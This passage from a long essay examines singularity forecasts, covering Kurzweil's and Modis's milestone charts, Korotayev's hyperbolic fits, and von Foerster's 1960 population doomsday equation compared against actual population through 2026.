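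Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's description of a black hole, published in 1916, contained a singularity at the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can return. Physicists took decades to establish that this singularity came only from the choice of coordinates. The singularity at the centre of the black hole remains in all coordinates, and physicists call it essential, in a different sense from the one in complex analysis.

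A coordinate singularity could therefore occur in the real world without anything strange happening. Ord considers the time horizon used by the research organisation METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, to be somewhat like the time between failures. An infinite horizon would mean only that a system was perfectly reliable at the kind of task tested. It would also do little to drive an intelligence explosion, because the horizon measures how long a system can work, not how fast, and so gives little reason to expect shorter generation times.

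Even a real singularity in one measure, such as Ord's example of computational efficiency, could happen without other abilities improving as much. A system with unlimited effective computing power might still do badly at tasks whose answers nobody has a clear way to score, since much recent progress in AI has come from training on answers that a computer can check.

### More computing power, but how much more value?

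Very different technologies can be compared in terms of money, and the Australian economist John Quiggin used this measure to test Kurzweil's argument. In his *Singularity draft review* (2005), he wrote that only the appeal to Moore's law seemed worth taking seriously. Outside computing, he argued, progress had "slowed to a crawl". Americans spent more time driving to work and the shops than they had a generation earlier, and biotechnology had recently produced nothing comparable to penicillin or the contraceptive pill.

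Computers that double in speed every two years become about a thousand times faster in twenty. Quiggin thought they might do mostly the same things as before, almost instantly and at almost no cost, and eventually stop contributing to economic growth. Or digital methods might take over more and more of the economy, as they had already done in photography and music, and those parts would grow at the pace of computing. Quiggin estimated that when communications became digital, around 1990, their rate of progress jumped from 4 or 5 per cent a year to 70 per cent. A few years of such growth across the whole economy would be extraordinary even without a singularity.

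He argued in *Elasticity and progress* (2005) that the price elasticity of demand for computation determines which of these happens. This is the percentage by which the amount people buy rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. At an elasticity of exactly one, halving the price doubles the amount bought, and total spending stays the same. Ten halvings make computing about a thousand times cheaper. If people buy three times as much at each halving, spending rises by half each time and ends up 58 times as high. If they buy only 1.5 times as much, spending falls by a quarter each time and ends up at about 6 per cent of its original level.

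Only an elasticity very close to one would let the economy keep growing at its usual 3 per cent or so. Economists call such a result a knife-edge and normally distrust it, but Quiggin suggested that it might hold because many problems may resemble weather forecasting, in which each equal improvement requires multiplying the computing power. In 2005 he judged the elasticity to be a little above one. One reader thought it must be well above one, since computing had spread from a couple of government machines in the 1940s to every car and phone.

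Quiggin reposted the review in October 2026, in *The Singularity has been postponed*, and again in November, as *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026). The November introduction applies the argument to tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies use to measure and charge for usage. Tokens are becoming much cheaper and demand is growing fast, but perhaps not fast enough to pay for the data centres. Quiggin expects AI to take over the economy if superintelligent agents arrive, and investors to lose most of their money if AI transforms only some fields, such as coding and mathematics. He finds the second outcome "a bit more plausible" but thinks nobody can be sure.

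His 2005 premise that computing showed no sign of slowing is now out of date. Jonathan Koomey (2026) reports in *What's next for computing?* that transistor counts up to 2025 show Moore's law slowing. Slower price falls would delay both outcomes but would not determine which one occurs.

The elasticity argument shows that doubling computing power need not double anything people pay for. It is weaker evidence of how useful computing is, because spending is a poor guide to benefit. Drinking water, for example, is cheap, but nobody can live without it. The elasticity can also change. People want only so many faster spreadsheets, but if a computer can replace an engineer, employers could spend the engineer's salary on it.

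William Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, built a growth model around this kind of replacement. The most important factor in the model is how easily information can substitute for conventional inputs such as labour. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes one of his simulations, in which technology improves by a steady 10 per cent a year and substitution is fairly easy. Growth in output accelerates while the rate of innovation stays constant, the reverse of Quiggin's first possibility. Nordhaus also checked six signs of an approaching singularity, found that four pointed against one, and concluded that it was not near. Those tests used data from before the current AI boom.

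### Dating the singularity and seeing past it

Even with a good unit, a forecaster has to decide how far to extend the curve. In the 2007 post *Three Major Singularity Schools*, Yudkowsky objected to extending it as far as 2099, arguing that nobody can predict the part that smarter-than-human minds would shape.

This objection does not apply to a curve that stops at the singularity. Vinge's 1993 essay predicted when superhuman intelligence would arrive and treated what came after it as unforeseeable. These claims are consistent, because predicting when something will happen does not require predicting what will follow.

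Kurzweil's 20,000 years are much more exposed. All but about 460 of the 20,460 come after 2045, his date for the singularity.

One reply is that people can predict a quantity without predicting its consequences. An Elo rating, for example, gives a good estimate of how many games a program will win but no information about its moves. A forecaster might likewise predict how much computing a dollar will buy in 2060 without knowing what the machines will do with it. Kurzweil goes further and says that seeing beyond the event horizon is difficult "although not impossible".

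The reply does not cover everything Kurzweil predicts. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the reasoning behind the 2045 date as an extrapolation of hardware, which predicts a quantity, combined with a guess about consequences, specifically how much machine computation it would take to disrupt society.

Elo ratings are also reliable only because the players keep trying to win under the same rules. The price of computing in 2060 would depend on what superhuman designers wanted to build, so even a numerical forecast needs an assumption about their aims. Predictions based on physical limits are safer, because a limit such as the speed of light would hold whatever the designers wanted.

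Yudkowsky's other objection was that an intelligence explosion would push progress above the old trend. Kurzweil answers in *The Six Epochs* that the trend already includes the machines, since the pace would eventually become too fast for human researchers to sustain without the shift to nonbiological intelligence. But his 2001 essay describes scientists who are a million times more intelligent than today's and work a million times faster, making a century of progress in an hour. If the pace doubles only once a decade, a century of progress will still take about five weeks in 2100 and will not fit into an hour until the 2190s. If such scientists appeared earlier, the ten-year doubling time would no longer hold.

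## Do the great events of history come faster and faster?

Kurzweil's claim that the pace of paradigm shifts doubles every decade needs a list of shifts with dates. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) presents several such lists as charts, the best known of which is "Countdown to Singularity".

Each point on the chart is an event. Its position along the bottom shows how long ago the event happened, and its height shows how many years passed before the next one. In the usual version both scales are logarithmic, so each equal step along them multiplies the number of years by ten. The origin of life, 4 billion years ago, came 2 billion years before the next event. The invention of writing, about 4,900 years ago, came about 2,500 years before the next. The points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

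### Where the milestones came from

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, tried to trace the data. He found no source for one version of the chart, but another uses a list by Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, explains that he collected 15 timelines of the most important events since the Big Bang, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. He sorted their 302 events by date and turned clusters of events into 28 "canonical" milestones, each dated to roughly the average of its cluster.

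Modis acknowledges weaknesses in the data. Only 12 of the timelines were independent (elsewhere in the same chapter he says 13). One consisted of his own guesses. Another, from a Nobel laureate in chemistry, had no dates, so Modis added them. A third was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Averaging also shifted the dates of some events. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs appears at about 55 million years ago, 11 million years too late.

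A more serious problem is that Modis looked for clusters of events in time intervals that get wider further into the past. One milestone combines the Cambrian explosion, in which most major groups of animals appeared, with the first trees, insects and reptiles, although these events span some 200 million years. The transistor and the internet are separate milestones, although they are less than fifty years apart. A method that merges old events and separates recent ones will produce shrinking gaps from almost any set of dates.

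Modis also had to calculate the amount of change from the dates. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all 28 milestones are about equally important. The change is then one divided by the gap between milestones, which is calculated without measuring how much the world changed.

### Schmidhuber's halving lifetimes

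The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber found a neater pattern in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006). He began with computing. The first mechanical calculator dates from 1623, Charles Babbage's design for a programmable computer from about two centuries later, the theory of computation and the first working programmable computers from the 1930s and early 1940s, and the World Wide Web from 1990. The gaps are roughly 200, 100 and 50 years, so the next radical change was due after another 25, in 2015, and the series would converge around 2040.

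He then extended the pattern to all of human history, using an 80-year lifetime as the unit. The calendar dates in the table follow from his formula.

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Date | Some of the events listed |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | about 38,900 BC | modern humans spread from Africa |
| 256 | about 18,400 BC | bow and arrow |
| 128 | about 8200 BC | agriculture |
| 64 | about 3100 BC | writing |
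| 32 | about 520 BC | Greek democracy and science |
| 16 | 760 | printing in China |
| 8 | 1400 | Renaissance, printing in Europe, Reformation |
| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, steam engines |
| 2 | 1880 | electricity, combustion engines |
| 1 | 1960 | commercial computers, spacecraft |
| ½ | 2000 | personal computers, the Web |
| ¼ | 2020 | still to come in 2006 |

Schmidhuber allows each date an error of not much more than 10 per cent. For the entry at 1400, 10 per cent is about 64 years either way, but the events he groups there range from the thirteenth-century Mongol Empire to the Reformation, which began in 1517. The next step is due in 2020 on this list but in 2015 on the shorter one.

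Each interval in this pattern is half as long as the one before, unlike in Kurzweil's doubling per decade, so infinitely many intervals fit before 2040. Schmidhuber calls the end of the series the Omega point, a term he takes from the philosopher Pierre Teilhard de Chardin.

### Fitting a date to the curve

Korotayev wanted to know which curve Modis's list follows. He replaced each gap with a rate, so that a gap of 100 years became 0.01 milestones a year, and looked for the formula that fitted best. It was

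rate = 2.054/(2029 − t),

where t is the calendar year. This is hyperbolic growth, with a finite-time singularity in 2029. The fit has an R² of 0.999, which means that the curve accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variation in the data. Two thousand years before 2029, the formula gives about one milestone per thousand years. Two hundred years before, it gives about one per century.

Korotayev criticises Kurzweil for calling this pattern exponential. On this hyperbola, the pace of milestones took a thousand years to double in the year 29, and the doubling time did not fall to ten years until around 2009. Kurzweil's rule of one doubling per decade therefore cannot fit the earlier milestones. If milestones came every ten years in 2000 and the pace had doubled every decade before that, they would have come about every 10,000 years in 1900. In Modis's list, the gap after 1900 is 50 years.

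A second list gave nearly the same result. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled 20 turning points, mostly from Russian books, without knowing of Modis's work, and the two men shared no sources. Korotayev's best fit to Panov's list was close to 1.886/(2027 − t), again with an R² of 0.999. World population followed a curve of the same form until about 1970. Korotayev had doubted both lists and still had many complaints about their events and dates, but this agreement persuaded him that they reflect a real regularity in the past four billion years.

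However, he does not expect a singularity. He reads the date as a sign that the acceleration is about to end, and thinks a slowdown began several decades before that date.

Other methods give other dates. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) fitted the same two lists with a model in which new things arise from combinations of existing ones, and got a date of 2058, give or take 18 years, for Modis's list. But they treated his ages as years before 2020, when he had counted from 2000. With that corrected, their method gives about 2038.

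| List | Who fitted it | Date of the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Modis | Modis, extending an exponential fit | 2022 or 2023 |
| Modis | Korotayev | 2029 |
| Modis | Bellina and colleagues | 2058 ± 18 (about 2038 if corrected) |
| Panov | Panov | 2004 |
| Panov | Bellina and colleagues | 2016 ± 3 |
| Panov | Korotayev | 2027 |

Bellina and colleagues conclude that the singularity's estimated date depends heavily on where a list of milestones ends, and that a reliable estimate is almost impossible. They also argue that the singularity disappears if milestones arrive one at a time instead of continuously. In their step-by-step version, the next two milestones are due in 2045 and 2065, the second after the supposed singularity. But each gap is about two-thirds of the one before, so the gaps add up to a finite total. By Ord's Zeno condition, this version still has a singularity, but moves it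 to about 2103 on their calendar or 2083 on the corrected one.

### How a list can produce the pattern by itself

Schmidhuber asked readers to be skeptical of his own list. He was born in 1963, very much wanted to witness the Omega point, and could not expect to live long past 2040, so he might have noticed the patterns that suited him and overlooked others. Kurzweil had drawn on lists by several historians, but they were all contemporaries and might share the same bias.

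Schmidhuber suggested that a historian in 1525 could also have found convergence. Printing with movable type reached Europe around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, history would converge around 1540.

Schmidhuber suggested that people's memories and history books may give equal space to longer and longer stretches of the past. The period between four and eight lifetimes ago would get about as much space as the period between two and four lifetimes ago, although it is twice as long. Important events would then seem to speed up towards the present whenever anyone looked back. Schmidhuber (2012) repeated both the claim that history is converging and the question of whether memory creates that impression.

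The algebra is short. Suppose that each event on a list is k times as old as the next one. If one event happened a years ago, the next happened a/k years ago, and the gap between them is

a − a/k = (1 − 1/k) × a.

The gap is always the same fraction of the age, so a graph of gap against age is a straight line on both ordinary and logarithmic scales. The formula doesn't include the observer's date. If k is 2, someone in 1500 and someone in 2000 can both list events from 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago. They will draw the same line, and each will see the gaps shrink toward zero as the events approach their own year.

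The same assumption, that each event is k times as old as the next, produces a hyperbola. One divided by the gap between two successive events equals k/(k − 1) divided by the age of the earlier one. If k is 2, then k/(k − 1) is 2, close to the values of 2.054 and 1.886 that Korotayev found. In Modis's list, from the Milky Way to the milestone of 1950, each event is on average about 2.1 times as old as the next.

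The very high R² is less impressive than it looks. The events' ages range from ten billion years to five years, and the gap after an event can never be longer than the time from that event to the present. A list of old and recent events will therefore roughly follow the expected pattern, with long gaps between the old events and short gaps between the recent ones. If 27 dates were placed at random on a logarithmic timeline of this length, a fit on logarithmic scales would typically give an R² above 0.95. The remaining few per cent come from the events being more evenly spaced than random dates would be.

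The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) suggests why list makers might space events this way. They want to cover a very long period and include recent events that matter to their readers. An ordinary timeline would crowd the recent events together, so they use one on which each mark is ten times as far back as the last, and spread events evenly along it. Someone in 1600 would have listed as many world-shaking events for the previous century as people now list for the twentieth, but people today reduce the sixteenth century to "the Reformation".

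The post proves that this habit would produce the line, but it doesn't test whether list makers have the habit. Modis's widening intervals are some evidence that at least one list maker had it. The blogger had earlier proposed a different explanation for the last two thousand years, that a larger population makes more breakthroughs, and could not say how much of the pattern is due to the habit and how much to population.

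Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) tries the exercise for 1906. The printing press was then about 450 years old, the steam engine 200, the railway 100, the telegraph 70, the telephone 30 and radio 12. The post jokes that humans were due to transcend biology around 1945. (The gaps in this list actually shrink to nothing close to 1906 itself.)

It also points out that logarithmic scales make large dating errors look small. On an axis that covers ten powers of ten, a date that is wrong by a factor of two moves a point by only 3 per cent of the width. Grouping events also helps the points fit a line. Kurzweil's chart combines the telephone, electricity and radio into one event, although each was arguably as revolutionary as the computer. If they were plotted as three events about 15 years apart, they would not fit the line.

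Modis had similar doubts about his own list. Someone told him he should have included Facebook, arguing that it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether people in a thousand years would know what Facebook or the internet was. He wrote that the fading of old events from collective memory would be enough to explain the pattern, even without any acceleration.

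### Extending the line to the present

In September 2005 the American blogger Kevin Drum noticed that the points on Kurzweil's chart stop about 30 years before the book came out. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*, he extended the line to the previous month, which implied that inventions on the scale of the computer should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Drum agreed with Kurzweil that intelligent machines were coming, but asked where these inventions were.

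Kurzweil replied by email that one cannot validly extend a line on a log-log plot, which has two logarithmic scales. The chart shows only that change has accelerated in the past. It cannot show the future, because a logarithmic scale of years before the present cannot go past the present. A forecast needs a chart with an ordinary time axis, such as his chart of how quickly people adopted the telephone, television and mobile phone.

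This is right about extending the line into the future, but Drum only filled in the 30 years before 2005, which the chart's time axis covers. If the line describes the past, it should describe those years too.

The objection would not apply to a hyperbola that converges later than 2005. Korotayev's formula gives a rate in 2005 of about one milestone every 12 years, not one a week. But it gives a literal singularity in 2029, which Kurzweil does not want.

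The technology writer Kevin Kelly took Drum's argument further in his 2006 essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium. He imagines Benjamin Franklin drawing the chart in 1800 and finding that the line points to a singularity in that year. (Franklin died in 1790, but the argument works with any observer.) The inventors of radio and the builders of the first cities would also have found the line pointing to their own time. Kelly reposted the essay some twenty years later with a note calling the singularity "an ongoing illusion".

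Kelly goes too far in saying that every log-log graph shows a singularity at the present. If great events had come once a century throughout history, and someone had listed them all, the line would have been flat. The chart's claim could therefore have been false, but nobody would list the 40 million events needed to show that it was.

His other argument is that an exponential curve drawn on ordinary scales always looks nearly vertical at its right-hand edge, wherever it ends. If the graph is extended by ten years, the part that looked nearly vertical becomes a gentle slope leading up to a new steep section. This is a good objection to what Kurzweil calls the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon turns explosive. An exponential has no knee, because the place where it appears to bend depends on how tall the graph is.

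In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" but gave a better answer to Kelly's second point. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 20,000 and then 40,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the network grew from 10 million to 20 million and then 40 million. The curve looked the same, but the effect on the world was far greater. A smooth exponential can therefore have a turning point at the level where it starts to matter to people, though a chart of milestones does not show what that level is.

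### Do the independent lists settle the matter?

One of the two main replies to the selection objection is that lists from different people and countries agree, as Korotayev found with Modis and Panov. This agreement rules out copying, but not a shared habit of selection. Both men wrote around 2000, had similar ideas about which recent events were important, and tried to fit billions of years into a few dozen entries. If memory works as Schmidhuber suggests, that alone should make independent list makers agree.

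Between about 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten milestones and Panov seven, and Korotayev himself calls the correlation between them "really weak". Modis includes the first flowering plants, the first orangutan and the differentiation of human DNA types, and Panov has none of these. Yet the two lists produce almost the same curve, so its shape probably comes from how people space events on a list.

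The second reply is that simple selection would make the gaps vanish in the year someone drew up the list, but Korotayev's dates for this are more than twenty years later. If a hyperbola converges D years after the present, the gap between events is proportional to their age plus D. On Korotayev's curve, D would have been 229 years for Franklin's contemporaries, and their most recent gaps would have levelled off at about 110 years instead of shrinking towards zero. A real hyperbola therefore looks different at different dates, which Kelly overlooks.

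Only the last few events can determine D, because adding 29 years to an age of 4 billion makes almost no difference. In Panov's list, the last gap runs from the information revolution of 1950 to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Multiplying those 41 years by 1.886 and adding the result to 1950 gives 2027, the same date as the fit to the whole list. In Modis's list, the last gap runs from 1950 to the internet and the human genome in 1995, and that gap alone gives about 2042. If Modis had instead chosen the personal computer and dated it to 1980, the same calculation would have given 2012.

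If the selection objection is right, the calculated date should also fall somewhat in the future. It takes a few years to recognise that an event was historic, so the newest entry on a list is rarely very new, and the last gap looks a little too long. Schmidhuber's imagined historian of 1525 gets a date 15 years ahead. According to Korotayev, the American historian Henry Adams actually calculated a singularity from human history in 1909, with one version giving 1921 and another 2025.

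History may still have accelerated. Stone tools stayed much the same for hundreds of thousands of years, while technology changed far faster in the twentieth century. The growth rate of world population also rose for a long time, and that measure doesn't depend on which events historians remember. The milestone lists add little to this evidence and are a poor basis for dating a singularity. A stronger test would use one fixed rule to choose events from history books written in different centuries, then check whether later books give later dates of convergence.

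### The milestones that should have happened by now

Modis made two forecasts from his list, counting from 2000, and the first assumed that the exponential pattern would continue. The next milestones would come in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and by 2022 there would be a new one every six days. He remarked that the pattern implied more milestones in 2025 alone than in the entire twentieth century. His list has three for that century, if one counts the entry at 1900, so 2025 should have brought at least four events comparable to the transistor or the discovery of DNA's structure, but it did not. Modis had meant the forecast as a reason to reject the exponential pattern, though he warned that the date could easily be off by more than 20 years.

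His own forecast was that the pattern would turn into an S-curve, with the next milestone in 2033 and another in 2078. In 2012 he saw no obvious candidate for an earlier one. His forecast now looks too slow, because AI systems that converse and write software have been in wide use since the early 2020s and are at least as strong a candidate for a milestone as the internet was in 2000.

Starting from 1995, Korotayev's formula gives the next milestones as about 2012, 2020, 2024 and the summer of 2026. He did not publish these dates, since he expected the curve to bend first. Other dates would have been nearly as easy to match to events as 2012, when neural networks made a breakthrough in image recognition, or 2020, when a pandemic began. Someone looking back from 2100 might also combine everything since 2012 into one milestone called "artificial intelligence".

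The step Schmidhuber expected by 2015 has the same difficulty. He predicted that some computers would match the raw computing power of a brain by then, and he was working on the kind of learning machines that soon became important. If the step was the rise of AI, it came at roughly the right time, although most people noticed it only in 2022. But he had not specified in advance what event would count, so it is hard to say what would have proved him wrong.

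In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a talk quoted on organism.earth, he has since compared the change to the emergence of life 3.5 billion years ago. Nothing on his 2006 list is as big. If one step can be so much bigger than the others, the gaps between steps are a poor measure of how fast history moves.

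## What became of the forecast that population would become infinite in November 2026?

World population is a better test of a finite-time singularity than a list of milestones, and the date of one forecast based on it has now passed. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated in *Doomsday*, a paper in *Science*, that if population went on growing as it had for two thousand years, it would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. By then there were about 8.3 billion people. A month before the date, DeGeurin (2026) noted in the article *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* that demographers in dozens of countries now worry about falling birth rates instead.

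Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems. Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students.

### The equation

Biologists usually expect crowding to slow a population's growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for the same food, so their numbers follow an S-curve and level off. Von Foerster and his students thought humans were different because they can communicate. Animals that cannot cooperate play something close to a zero-sum game, in which one animal's gain is another's loss. People form coalitions, and in the extreme case the whole population acts as a single player against nature. A larger population then forms a stronger coalition, which protects its members better and improves their living conditions.

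The paper expressed this through "productivity", by which it meant births minus deaths per head, not economic output. It assumed that productivity rises with a power of the population N, so that

dN/dt = a₀ × N^(1 + 1/k),

where a₀ and k are constants. The solution is N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, where t is the calendar year, K is another constant and t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. If k is exactly 1, the curve is a hyperbola.

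To find the constants, the authors collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, leaving out any that seemed to be copied from one another. The best fit was

N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was about 7 per cent. The method did not force k to be close to 1, but the fitted value was 0.990 ± 0.009. Each doubling of the population therefore takes about half of the time remaining before the forecast date. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that this implied a doubling every 30 years or so in 1960, every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

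The authors were impressed by how stable the date was. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the evidence available in his day to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran the equation backwards for fun. It gives a plausible 200,000 people a million years ago, but puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

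### How serious were they?

The choice of 13 November was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The figure 2026.87 falls in the middle of November, but von Foerster's paper gives a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so the date could fall anywhere from May 2021 to May 2032.

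Von Foerster did not believe population would become infinite either. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported this in 1960 and explained that he wanted to draw attention to population growth. Von Foerster's paper says that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death", and then proposes a "peoplo-stat" that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. This meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. The paper mentions a heavy tax on larger families as one option.

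The curve itself was serious. The paper became a sensation (MacEachern, 2026, *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*), and mathematicians and demographers attacked it in the letters pages of *Science*. The authors stood by their calculations, according to the bdnews24 report *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (2026).

Luis Rocha, a researcher who discussed the paper with von Foerster, thinks that critics who grade it as a prediction have misunderstood it. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026), he argues that its larger point was that extrapolation fails in systems that adapt and regulate themselves. The last page of von Foerster's paper supports this reading by arguing that people can take control of their own numbers. But the same page also relies quite heavily on extrapolation, concluding "with considerable confidence"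 that technology will keep up with population for at least three more generations because it had done so for more than a hundred.

### The forecast and the count

The table compares the equation's predictions with the actual population. The population figures up to 2011 are UN milestones as listed by FindEasy. The last figure is the UN's projection for 1 July 2026, from its 2024 revision, as given in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

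| Year | Equation, billions | Actual, billions | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 6% too low |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 11% too low |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 6% too low |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 13% too high |
| 2011 | 12.0 | 7.0 | 71% too high |
| 2026 | about 475 | 8.3 | 57 times too high |

The forecast was good for about thirty years. According to bdnews24, it was more accurate than most demographers' projections through the 1970s and 1980s, and the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that it began to lose accuracy only around 1993.

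The forecast was less accurate about growth rates than about population size. Between 1960 and 1974 the real population grew by about 2.1 per cent a year, faster than the 1.7 per cent in the equation. Between 1974 and 1987 real growth fell to 1.7 per cent, while the equation's rose to 2.2. Over the next twelve years the figures were 1.5 and 3.0. Real growth had therefore fallen below the equation's rate by the late 1970s, but the population was still ahead because of the earlier spurt, and the equation did not catch up until about 1993. Its underestimate of the earlier growth and overestimate of the later growth cancelled out that year, which is why the forecast can appear to have failed only then.

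### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster's coalition was a rather vague explanation for the curve. The economist Michael Kremer gave a clearer one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Everyone can use an idea at once, unlike a field or a loaf of bread. If each person has some small chance of a useful idea, twice as many people will have twice as many ideas, and technology will improve at twice the percentage rate.

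Kremer combined this with an assumption from Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow its food supply. For most of history, better farming did not make people richer for long, because more of their children survived and ate the extra food. Population therefore grew roughly in step with technology.

- Technology A improves in proportion to the number of people: (dA/dt)/A = gN, where g is a constant.
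- Population follows technology, so (dN/dt)/N is proportional to (dA/dt)/A.

Together these give dN/dt = cN², where c is a constant. The solution is a hyperbola, and the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the population. With von Foerster's constants, a population of 300 million grows by about 0.16 per cent a year, and one of 3 billion by about 1.6 per cent.

Kremer also had evidence that did not come from the curve. When the ice sheets melted, around 12,000 years ago, the rising sea separated five regions: Eurasia with Africa, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island, north-east of Tasmania. If more people have more ideas, the larger regions should have developed technology faster. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa had the most advanced technology and the densest population, with the Americas next and Australia well behind. Tasmanians had simpler tools than mainland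 Australians, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Although five regions are not many, and Eurasia may simply have had better plants and animals to domesticate, the theory could have failed this test.

### What broke the curve

The Malthusian half of the mechanism stopped working. In one country after another, people had fewer children as they became richer, and technology began to raise incomes instead of population. The average number of children per woman has fallen from about 5.3 in 1963 to about 2.2 (James, 2026, *In 1963, the average woman on had about 5.3 children*). Kremer allowed for this in a fuller version of his model, in which population growth rises with income at first and then falls.

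The UN expects global fertility to fall below replacement, the level at which each generation just replaces itself, around 2050. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports an analysis finding that it probably already has. Population can keep growing for decades afterward because so many people are still young.

Cohen, quoted in Gibbs, says that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is a little harsh, because von Foerster's paper correctly identified the birth rate as the variable to control, and the rate has since fallen by slightly more than the half proposed in the paper. But the paper described control as extraordinarily difficult and as something for governments to impose. Some governments did impose it, China most harshly, but birth rates also fell in countries that never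 tried.

Even if families had not become smaller, population could not have followed the curve much longer. The fastest growth on record from births alone is about 4 per cent a year, and the equation requires faster growth than that from 2002.

The fit was close because more people produced more ideas, and more ideas produced more people. Both relationships held for the world as a whole throughout the period that the 24 estimates cover. Two thousand years of close fit were therefore good evidence that a cause had been at work, but the estimates could not show what would happen if either relationship stopped holding, and an error smaller than 7 per cent would not have helped. The relevant evidence available in 1960 was in the birth records of particular countries. French families had been getting smaller since around 1800, and British ones since the late nineteenth century, although the baby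 boom after the Second World War made this easy to overlook.

### Fitting the curve again

Better data cast doubt on the claim that a single hyperbola fits two thousand years of population growth. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko fitted estimates from 10,000 BC to 2023. He plotted one divided by the population, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity. From about 1700 to 2000, the points lie close to a line that reaches zero in 2030. Before 1700, they follow a different line, about a quarter as steep, which would not reach zero for another eleven centuries. The hyperbola that puts the singularity in our own time therefore describes only three centuries of history. After 2000, the points bend away from the line and never reach zero.

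Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to fossil fuels. His equations have the same structure as Kremer's, with population and a second quantity each speeding up the other's growth. He measures the second quantity by the carbon dioxide in the air, which rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000. Feedback driven by ideas and feedback driven by fossil fuels can thus produce the same population curve. The growth would end for different reasons in each case, but the curve alone cannot show which kind of feedback caused it.

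The date is also less firm than von Foerster's margin of error suggests. An earlier version of the 2025 paper, Yakovenko (2024), in *The Mathematics of Population Growth*, put the singularity in 2026, four years earlier than the 2025 paper does. The physicists Johansen and Sornette tried singularity dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 on data up to 2000, and by Yakovenko's account got decent fits with all three by adjusting the exponent. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web article, finds that even a date around 2100 fits reasonably well if the exponent is 1.17.

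Yakovenko predicts that instead of reaching a singularity, population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030, then decline in a mirror image of its rise, to 5.8 billion by 2062. The UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*. Yakovenko's peak already looks too low, since the UN's figure for 2025 was 8.23 billion and the number is still rising. But the margin is small, and he used World Bank figures, which run slightly below the UN's. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) also puts the population in July 2026 at only 8.2 billion.

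His explanation for the slowdown is more convincing than the symmetrical decline. On a hyperbola, the time a population needs to grow by a fixed proportion shrinks by the same amount every century. Eventually it becomes shorter than a human life, and people cannot be born and grow up fast enough to keep to the curve.

### From people to output

Economic output might keep accelerating after population has stopped doing so, because its growth is not limited by the time children take to grow up. Forecasters have applied the same kind of curve to the economy and to innovation. For example, Heylighen writes in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* that a hyperbolic model of innovation would forecast a singularity around 2040.

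For most of history, however, estimates of output depend on estimates of population. Nobody measured the world economy in the year 1000, so economists estimate its size largely by multiplying a guess at the population by an income close to subsistence. A hyperbola in the population series will therefore reappear in the output series.

Robin Hanson, the economist who had questioned Yudkowsky's four-year series, interpreted the record as a few long stretches of steady growth. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three modes, each with a constant doubling time. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and about every 900 years under farming. The doubling time for industry was estimated at about six years, though the economy as a whole was not yet growing that fast.

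Each mode is exponential, so nothing in this model becomes infinite. Growth accelerates through jumps between modes, each of which multiplies the growth rate by a hundred or more. Hanson suggested, though only "weakly", that another jump might come within a century and lead to an economy that doubles in days. The evidence is two earlier jumps. Yakovenko's break around 1700 fits Hanson's model rather better than it fits a single hyperbola, but neither the break nor the model explains why a third jump should follow.

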